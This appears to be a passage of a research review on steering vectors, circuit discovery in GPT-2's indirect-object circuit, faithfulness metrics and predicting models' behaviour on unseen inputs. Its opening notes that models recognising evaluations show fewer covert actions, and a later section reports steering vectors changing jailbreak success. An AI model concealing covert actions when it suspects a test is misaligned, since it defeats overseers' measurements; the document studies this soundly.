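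If training makes models recognise tests more often, the measured rate falls even when a and b stay the same. With the same values of a and b, raising q from 50% to 90% would cut the rate from 2% to 0.4%. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Covert actions may also be rarer in ordinary use, because the tests were built to tempt the models into them and most everyday tasks offer little temptation.

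### How a steering vector works

A developer can also leave the weights alone and alter the activations directly. A steering vector v is a direction that the developer adds to the activations h at some layer as the model runs:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Researchers also use such directions to predict the effects of fine-tuning and to audit released models.

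The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave the model the same multiple-choice question x with two different answers, one that showed the behaviour (y₊) and one that did not (y₋). They then averaged the difference in activations over the dataset D:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

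Suppose activations have only two dimensions and we want to make a model more formal. In the first pair of answers, the formal one gives (3, 2) and the informal one (1, 1), a difference of (2, 1). In the second, the formal one gives (3, 1) and the informal one (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is v = (2, 0). If a new prompt produces activations (1, 3), steering with α = 0.5 adds 0.5v and changes them to (2, 3).

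The effect of steering on the output depends on the rest of the network. If the later layers added the two numbers, steering would raise every prompt's formality score by exactly 1. Suppose instead that they multiply the numbers, which also fits both training pairs, since the formal answers score 6 and 3 and the informal ones 1 and 2. Steering then makes the answer to the new prompt more formal, raising its score from 3 to 6. But the same vector makes the answer to a prompt at (1, −1) less formal, because it moves the prompt to (2, −1) and lowers the score from −1 to −2.

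### Steering on different inputs and prompts

Such reversals occur in real models. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, using Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, two models that are now old. On several of these sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions, even when it worked on average.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. For some datasets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled B, and for others when it was labelled A, although the researchers had assigned the labels at random while computing the vectors. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others.

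Steering carried over better when the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with a standard prompt, then applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the standard prompt were mostly easy to steer with the added instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering had a weaker effect on average with the added instructions, especially for Qwen.

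Steering vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because developers often want steering to produce behaviour a model does not normally show.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind, and found two ways to predict which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is to check whether the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions, because steering was more reliable when they did. In the formality example, each of the two differences has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the steering vector v. If the differences had been (2, 6) and (2, −6), v would be the same, but the similarity would be only 0.32.

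Steering was also more reliable when activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Both measurements can be made before steering the model. They help identify behaviours unsuited to steering, but not the individual inputs on which steering will fail.

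### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Asking the model for the desired behaviour is simpler, and often works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on two sizes of the model Gemma 2. The aim was to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

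| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights) | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns its direction by training | 0.54 |
| Steering with the average difference | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while steering with the average difference scored about 0.24 on both. Increasing the steering strength α did not solve this, because it always made the model worse at following the instruction.

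Directions that steered badly could still detect concepts very well. The average difference was one of the best methods for telling whether a text contained a concept, with a discrimination score of 0.94. So a direction can reliably accompany a concept without being able to produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to help select and label the features, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, though that would still leave them behind prompting. But the benchmark measures whether a method can add a topic to an answer, so a good score is little evidence that the method could prevent a dangerous answer. Prompting can also fail to prevent dangerous answers, because users can sometimes write prompts that defeat the developer's instructions.

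### Side effects

A steering vector for one behaviour can change others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors made from average differences in activations and found that they altered how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) succeeded. The effect was greater in larger models. The vectors interfered with the activations involved in refusing a request, and removing the part of the vector that caused this only partly restored the model's original safety. Steered models also refused more harmless requests.

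Making the vector perpendicular to the directions for behaviours that should stay the same does not always prevent side effects. In the example with two dimensions, v = (2, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), so steering leaves the second number unchanged. But if a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the output that depends on the second number still changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites a finding by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim that making vectors perpendicular does not eliminate interference between behaviours. It also cites evidence from Bas and Novak that the similarity between two vectors poorly predicts what steering will do. Researchers still disagree about whether they can infer side effects from a vector's overlap with safety-related directions.

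### From a better average to assured control

Training and steering improve average behaviour, and the improvement often carries over to new tasks. The thirtyfold fall in covert actions occurred on tasks outside the training data, and most steering vectors that worked with one prompt also worked with others.

Assured control would require an argument that covers every input. In the formality example, steering with α = 0.5 changes the score from h₁h₂ to (h₁ + 1)h₂. If an engineer could prove that h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at least 1 for every input in the range, the steered score would be at least 1 for all of them, including untested inputs.

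For a real model, the proof would have to cover thousands of dimensions, all the later layers, and prompts from people trying to make the model fail.

Some limits don't depend on the model's activations. If the payment system rejects every refund above £50, no training or steering can make an agent issue a larger one through that system. To verify the limit, the company can check a short piece of ordinary code instead of a network, but that code doesn't stop the agent from promising a customer £500.

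## How a circuit is found, and whether it holds for other inputs, tasks and models

Training and steering can change what a network does without anyone knowing how it does it. Researchers look for circuits to find out how, because a correct account would also apply to untested inputs. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model identifies which of two people received something.

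### A circuit for one kind of sentence

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues tested the model on sentences generated from 15 templates, with varying names, places and objects. The model's score, or logit, for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than for the other name. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

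Activation patching is the main tool for finding the parts of a circuit. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) demonstrates this on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed the sound of rain, the researchers replaced one early module's output with its output for the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed.

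Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes an activation only along a chosen route, such as from one attention head straight to the output. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they held no clue to the answer. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those, and so on back to the input. They found three main steps:

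1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these carry out the first step in a different way. A few lower the score of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

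### What a faithfulness score measures

If these heads are enough to solve the task, the model should still solve it without the other heads. Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with an average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit had an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They left the model's non-attention layers on in this test. When they disabled all but the first of those layers, the model failed. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part of the computation.

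Later studies usually report a normalised score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model G as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit ablated too. Suppose the full model scores 3, the fully ablated one −1 and the circuit 2. The faithfulness is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and the score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better.

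The score normally comes from averages, so it can hide large errors. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on every sentence, a circuit with 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest would have the same average. For single sentences, by contrast, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that many extremely bad scores come from dividing by a small number. If changing the input shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the ratio is 5, although the shifts differ by only 0.04.

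A circuit can also be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which can produce the answer. One copy alone gets a perfect score, but an explanation that mentions only that copy leaves out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the results:

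incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. The gap was small when the removed set K was random or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a score within 0.1 of the full model's. But it was a worse explanation, because even random removals showed that it was incomplete.

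The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated John, the wrong answer, as more likely than Mary 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

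### Automated search and attribution graphs

Researchers have since automated much of the search. One early method, ACDC, tests the connections (edges) between a model's parts by removing them one at a time, and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the model's output. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which is slow in a large network.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If patching would change an activation from a to a′, the estimated change in the output measure M is

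ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂a) · (a′ − a)

Here ∂M/∂a is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. Computing the estimates for all edges takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, however many edges there are. But the estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between a and a′. Suppose M stays at 0 until the activation reaches 1 and then rises by one for each further unit. Changing the activation from 0 to 3 raises M by 2, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at the start is 0.

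A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest. If the activation rises evenly, the average is 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 2.

Heads and layers are still large parts that can do several jobs. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use features instead. To build one, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, as Barez and colleagues explain in their review. This relative of the sparse autoencoder uses a small number of active features to reproduce the outputs of the model's non-attention layers. The researchers then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer for a single prompt. Such a graph is easier to read than a list of attention heads, at least after someone has pruned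 it and grouped its features.

The graph describes a replacement model. This model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt only because researchers add corrections for every remaining error and copy the attention patterns from the original run. When the transcoder's reconstructions fully replaced the original activations in one 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts. Barez and colleagues advise checking the match for each new model and task. Even an accurate graph for one prompt doesn't show that the model handles other prompts in the same way.

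### The same task in different words

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original IOI circuit on sentences on which it should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice, and a harder version mentions Mary a third time. If the model only ruled out repeated names, it would have no name left to choose, but it still ranked Mary above John about 89% of the time in the two-mention version.

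| Sentence | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | (none needed) |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The original analysis had found that only one input to the duplicate-token heads mattered, the second "John", so the test cut off all the others. In the new sentences, the circuit could therefore detect that "John" was repeated but not that "Mary" was, so it always rejected "John", which was the wrong answer.

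The full model doesn't have this advantage. When the researchers restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", the circuit's score fell to just under 80% of the model's. The new circuits used all 26 original heads and added 10 or 20 connections to the original 110. The model also did better when Mary's name came first, apparently because one head attends mainly to whichever name appears first. So the model reused the circuit's parts on the new sentences, but the three-step description would have predicted its answers wrongly, even though the circuit had passed its original test.

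In a broader test, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether each circuit remained faithful on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. These circuits contained only the most important 5% of edges, so some failures may have occurred because a useful edge fell just below the cut-off, not because the model used a different method.

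Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are". They found a circuit for each sentence and compared the circuits' edges using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups.

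Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because there is no limit to the ways a task can be worded. They also conclude that steering a task's circuit has unpredictable effects on unseen templates. If they are right, circuits are far from meeting the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, who would like to predict behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Wu and colleagues hoped that models trained to have fewer active connections would use one circuit for every wording, but found no strong evidence of this.

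*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studies verb agreement, but tests whether activations copied from one sentence template can control the verb in another. Its results are more encouraging, since the copied activations usually controlled the verb and the circuit also worked for 36 new pairs of verbs. Exceptions included sentences with an adverb before the verb, and activations from the simplest template, which transferred poorly to the others.

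The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Circuits can have the same effect while sharing few edges, and sharing many edges does not guarantee that they are interchangeable. In the comparisons by Rai and colleagues, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. For circuits of equal size, this is a small difference, equivalent to sharing about 70% versus 62% of their edges.

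The amount of rewording also affects how much a circuit changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate sentences on a scale. Rephrasing the instruction, a milder change than using a different sentence structure, changed the circuit about as much as finding it again from different examples did. In one case, the original and reworded circuits overlapped by 75%, compared with 65–70% for circuits found from two halves of the same data.

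When a circuit doesn't carry over to other inputs, the ability may not either. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in numerals with the same sums in verbal formats. Models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they did not use their numeral circuit on it. They could still fail when they did use it, so the circuit's absence predicts failure better than its presence predicts success.

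### Other tasks

The same attention head can do different jobs in different tasks. Induction heads copy the next word when completing a repeated name, but in the IOI circuit they supply the position of the first "John". Knowing what a head does in one task is therefore only a partial guide to its role in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2023 that a larger GPT-2 model reuses most of its IOI heads in a task about the colours of objects.

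Two circuits can share parts without being interchangeable. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, but only 28% of its edges belonged to both of the circuits found separately for the two tasks. The separate arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The search had combined two mechanisms into a circuit that looked like a single mechanism. The same could happen unnoticed whenever a researcher treats a mixture of problems as one task.

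### Other models

If training always produced the same mechanisms, explaining one model would help predict the next. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea, known as universality. Weak universality means that models develop similar algorithms but may encode them differently, while strong universality means that their internal representations also converge. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version in patterns that recur across models, but evidence for the strong version depends mostly on similarity measures that have proved fragile.

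Even the weak version is hard to test because researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network uses. A well-known dispute concerns very small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be all the ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

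In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The matrices differed between training runs, but all the networks used the same general algorithm. Stander and colleagues studied the same problem in 2024 and concluded that the networks instead sort the elements into cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that send the top card to third place. The two descriptions are mathematically related, so some evidence for one can look like evidence for the other. Claims about universality in large language models are harder to settle because nobody can write down the full task or every candidate algorithm.

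The IOI circuit has been only a rough guide to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that a few heads directly controlled the output, but some of these heads attended to neither name.

### Several explanations for one network

Two incompatible explanations of a network can both pass the usual tests, so the dispute over groups need not mean that one side made a mistake. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An algorithm could calculate this either as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

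Different algorithms can give the right output for all four possible inputs through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for those steps in the network by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm required. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several groups of neurons. Many circuits also reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

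One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option, and it works well for "exclusive or", where all the explanations make the same four predictions. It is riskier for a language model, because two explanations that agree on every tested sentence may disagree on a new one, just as models with equal test scores can behave differently elsewhere. Researchers could rule one out by testing both on sentences where they disagree, but they have to think of the alternative explanation first.

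### Parts that compensate

An ablation can make even the most important parts of a circuit look unimportant if other parts compensate. Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, and expected the model to fail. But the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over, including some that did not normally copy the correct name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that networks might compensate for disabled parts because of dropout, a technique that disables random parts during training and so favours networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues later reported similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, and named it the hydra effect. Compensation makes models harder to control as well as to explain, because disabling the circuit behind a harmful behaviour may not stop that behaviour. An ablation can also have different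 effects on familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Pathways that the network doesn't use

Patching can also make an irrelevant direction look important. Researchers often patch a subspace (one or more directions in the activations) instead of a whole head or layer. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that this can activate a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

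Suppose a network receives a number x and should return it. Its three activations are (x, x, 0), and its output is the first activation plus twice the third. Only the first contributes to the output, because the second isn't used and the third is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, giving (1, 1, 0), and on 5, giving (5, 5, 0). She patches the direction in which the second and third activations rise together. Their average is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so patching the first run adds 2 to each and produces (1, 3, 2). The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as when the input is 5. She might conclude that the network stores x in this direction, although it uses neither activation in normal operation. She could have discovered the mistake by patching the second or third activation alone, since either patch would have left the output at 1.

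### Features that depend on the seed

Attribution graphs and many other explanations use features from a learned dictionary, which raises the question of whether a second dictionary would contain the same ones. A standard sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into feature values z and then into a reconstruction D(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula does not require the features to be ones that the network itself uses, and different dictionaries can minimise the loss about equally well.

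Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features match between seeds. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, and broader groups of related features may be more stable. Rare features vary much more, which makes them harder to use for understanding rare behaviour.

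Combining the results of several random seeds makes them more robust but takes more compute. Another approach retrains the language model together with the autoencoder, so that the features overlap less and each activation can be described in terms of them in only one way. This gives a clearer account of the retrained model, but not necessarily of the original.

### Error bars and stricter tests

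Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from measuring them on a limited number of sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose treating a circuit as a statistical estimate with a margin of error. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also varied the wording, the type of ablation and the search method. Nearly all of these variations changed the circuits a great deal.

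Faster approximations were only part of the cause. Even when the researchers calculated every effect exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small, an edge's importance varied widely from sentence to sentence. They recommend repeating every circuit search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is.

Wu and colleagues reduced one source of this variation with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation, which is inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the calculation, where the gradient is 3, and from 1 to 4 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 4, which gives 8. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own half, which gives the correct answer, 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Across resampled datasets,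 CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so. CEAP cannot remove the variation between templates, which seems to reflect real differences in how the model works.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples in which the same edges matter, then finding a circuit for each group. In their tests, the circuits for different groups had distinct patterns of faithfulness. They treat the groups as hypotheses about separate mechanisms, which still need testing.

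Stricter causal tests check the explanation of how a circuit works, not only the list of its parts. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a head in the IOI circuit passes on only the position of the first "John", then swapping in its activation from a sentence with other names in the same positions should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the explanation is incomplete. Shared benchmarks such as MIB also let researchers compare search methods on the same tasks.

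Barez and colleagues want studies to report whether importance scores match actual causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether its parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. They also criticise many papers for reporting hand-picked examples and leaving out failures. By their estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The parts of the model outside the circuit may handle the unusual cases, which matter most for a claim about every input.

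## Tests of whether internals predict unseen behaviour

An incomplete explanation of a network can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the network will do. To test this, researchers can study the internals on familiar inputs, commit to a prediction about unfamiliar ones, and then run the network on them. The prediction also has to be more accurate than a guess made without looking inside. The successful prediction about repeated names, which was based on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, may not have met this standard.

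### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false, using training data chosen to fit two rules equally well. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment.) Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

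Counting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).

Nesting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string "(())" passes both rules, and "((()" fails both. The string ")(" passes the counting rule because it has one parenthesis of each kind, but it fails the nesting rule because it closes a parenthesis before opening one. The training data deliberately left out all strings like ")(", so it did not determine which rule a model should learn. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the kinds seen in training.

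The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 unfamiliar strings that pass only the counting rule. A model that counts should call all of them true, and a model that checks nesting should call all of them false. The 270 models differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and random seed. Of these, 66 followed the counting rule on every string, but only three followed the nesting rule on every string. Many of the rest followed one rule on most of the strings but not all.

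Eighteen models instead called an unfamiliar string true if it began with "(" and false if it began with ")". Their answers on familiar strings did not show this rule, which would have led them to wrongly accept about half of the false strings there. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar strings.

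### Reading the rule from attention

The models classify a string at its end, so Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head divides its attention from that position. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In the familiar string "())(((", the number of opening minus closing parentheses runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if some cut-off separates its attention to violations from its attention to other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

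They predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did classify most of the unfamiliar strings as false. About a third of the models that behaved this way had no such head, perhaps because a network can also check nesting by spreading its attention almost evenly.

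Li and colleagues also compared this test with two alternatives on models held out from the analysis. One was a random forest that used five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other used only the training settings. The table shows how well each method distinguished models that follow the nesting rule from models that don't.

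| Information used | New models, settings seen before | New models, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Anyone who has already trained many models with the same settings can forecast the rule better from the settings than from the internals. The internals help more when the settings are new, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has one large model and no copies to compare it with. However, the five statistics, which do not depend on any notion of a violation, worked as well as the hierarchical heads. The internals clearly contain information about the rule, and a forecaster could use it without interpreting them.

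### When the researchers removed the patterns

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use these heads by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

The results depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with either kind were more likely to follow the nesting rule. When the researchers flattened the attention, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, as one would expect, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. So the sign-matching heads interfered with the rule they were associated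 with. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The paper's appendix qualifies this result. The reversal appears when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sort heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tends to make models with either kind of head follow the nesting rule less. The two methods group the heads differently, partly because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads used to make the forecasts are therefore not quite the same as those that suppress the rule.

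The other ablation result raises a more general problem for circuit research. The effects of ablation on accuracy for familiar and unfamiliar inputs had a correlation of only 0.24. A head that can be disabled without changing results on familiar inputs may still matter a lot on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues think backup mechanisms may compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

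### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's, so both rules gave the same question. With "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

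This time, the researchers looked in each model's first three layers for an attention head that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models, and predicted that those models would follow the main-clause rule.

The published precision (76%) and recall (85%) imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model follows, but only slightly. Always guessing the main-clause rule would be right for about 53 of the 79 models, and guessing from the head would be right for about 57. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect.

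Li and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to look for patterns. In a larger model, a single head usually matters less, and nobody has a short list of the rules the model might follow on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested an existing model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict which of its answers would be right, using five tasks:

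- IOI, the task of identifying who received something
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two limits
- RAVEL, which tests factual knowledge
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction

The method starts from an account of how the model solves the task. The simplest account is a chain X → V → Y, where X is the input, V is an intermediate result and Y is the answer. In a simplified version of PriceTag, V would be whether the price is within the limits.

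The researchers first have to find V in the model's activations. They take two questions, a base and a source, and search for a set of directions Q that satisfies a swap test. The swap replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along Q:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r is an activation and I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. The first term keeps everything in the base activation except V, and the second adds V from the source. If Q is right, the model should answer the base question as if V had its value from the source. Training adjusts Q to make this happen as often as possible.

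Huang and colleagues then propose two ways to use V. The first, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new question and record its answer and the part of its activations that holds V.
2. Insert that part into the model's runs on k familiar questions that it is known to answer correctly.
3. Calculate the share of those runs that now produce the answer the inserted V should produce.

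Suppose the new question is whether an item priced at ₺7 costs between ₺5 and ₺9, and the model answers yes. The researcher inserts the V from this question into ten familiar questions in dollars, all of which have the answer no. If nine of the answers change to yes, the score is 0.9, and the model probably compared the prices in its usual way. If only four change, the score is 0.4. The model then probably reached its answer in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

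The second method, value probing, takes less computation because it needs no extra runs on familiar questions. The researchers train a linear classifier to recognise each possible value of V from the activations along Q. The score for a new question is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A split of 98% "within the limits" and 2% "outside" predicts a right answer, while a split of 55% and 45% suggests that the model hasn't clearly computed V.

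Counterfactual simulation and value probing can both miss an error if the model computes a clear but wrong value. In the basic version of counterfactual simulation, the expected answer is the one the model gave to the new question, so a model that confidently places ₺7 outside the limits could pass. Value probing would also detect a clear value. The methods catch errors to the extent that wrong answers come from muddled computations, which the experiments suggest is common.

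### Results on familiar and altered questions

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer. The other was a probe they trained on right and wrong answers, usually with activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured how well each method distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each.

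On familiar questions, looking for V sometimes improved predictions little or not at all. The last-token probe scored 0.96 on PriceTag and 0.94 on UnlearnHP, slightly above the best results for counterfactual simulation (0.91 and 0.92). On IOI, counterfactual simulation was almost perfect, but confidence alone reached 0.94.

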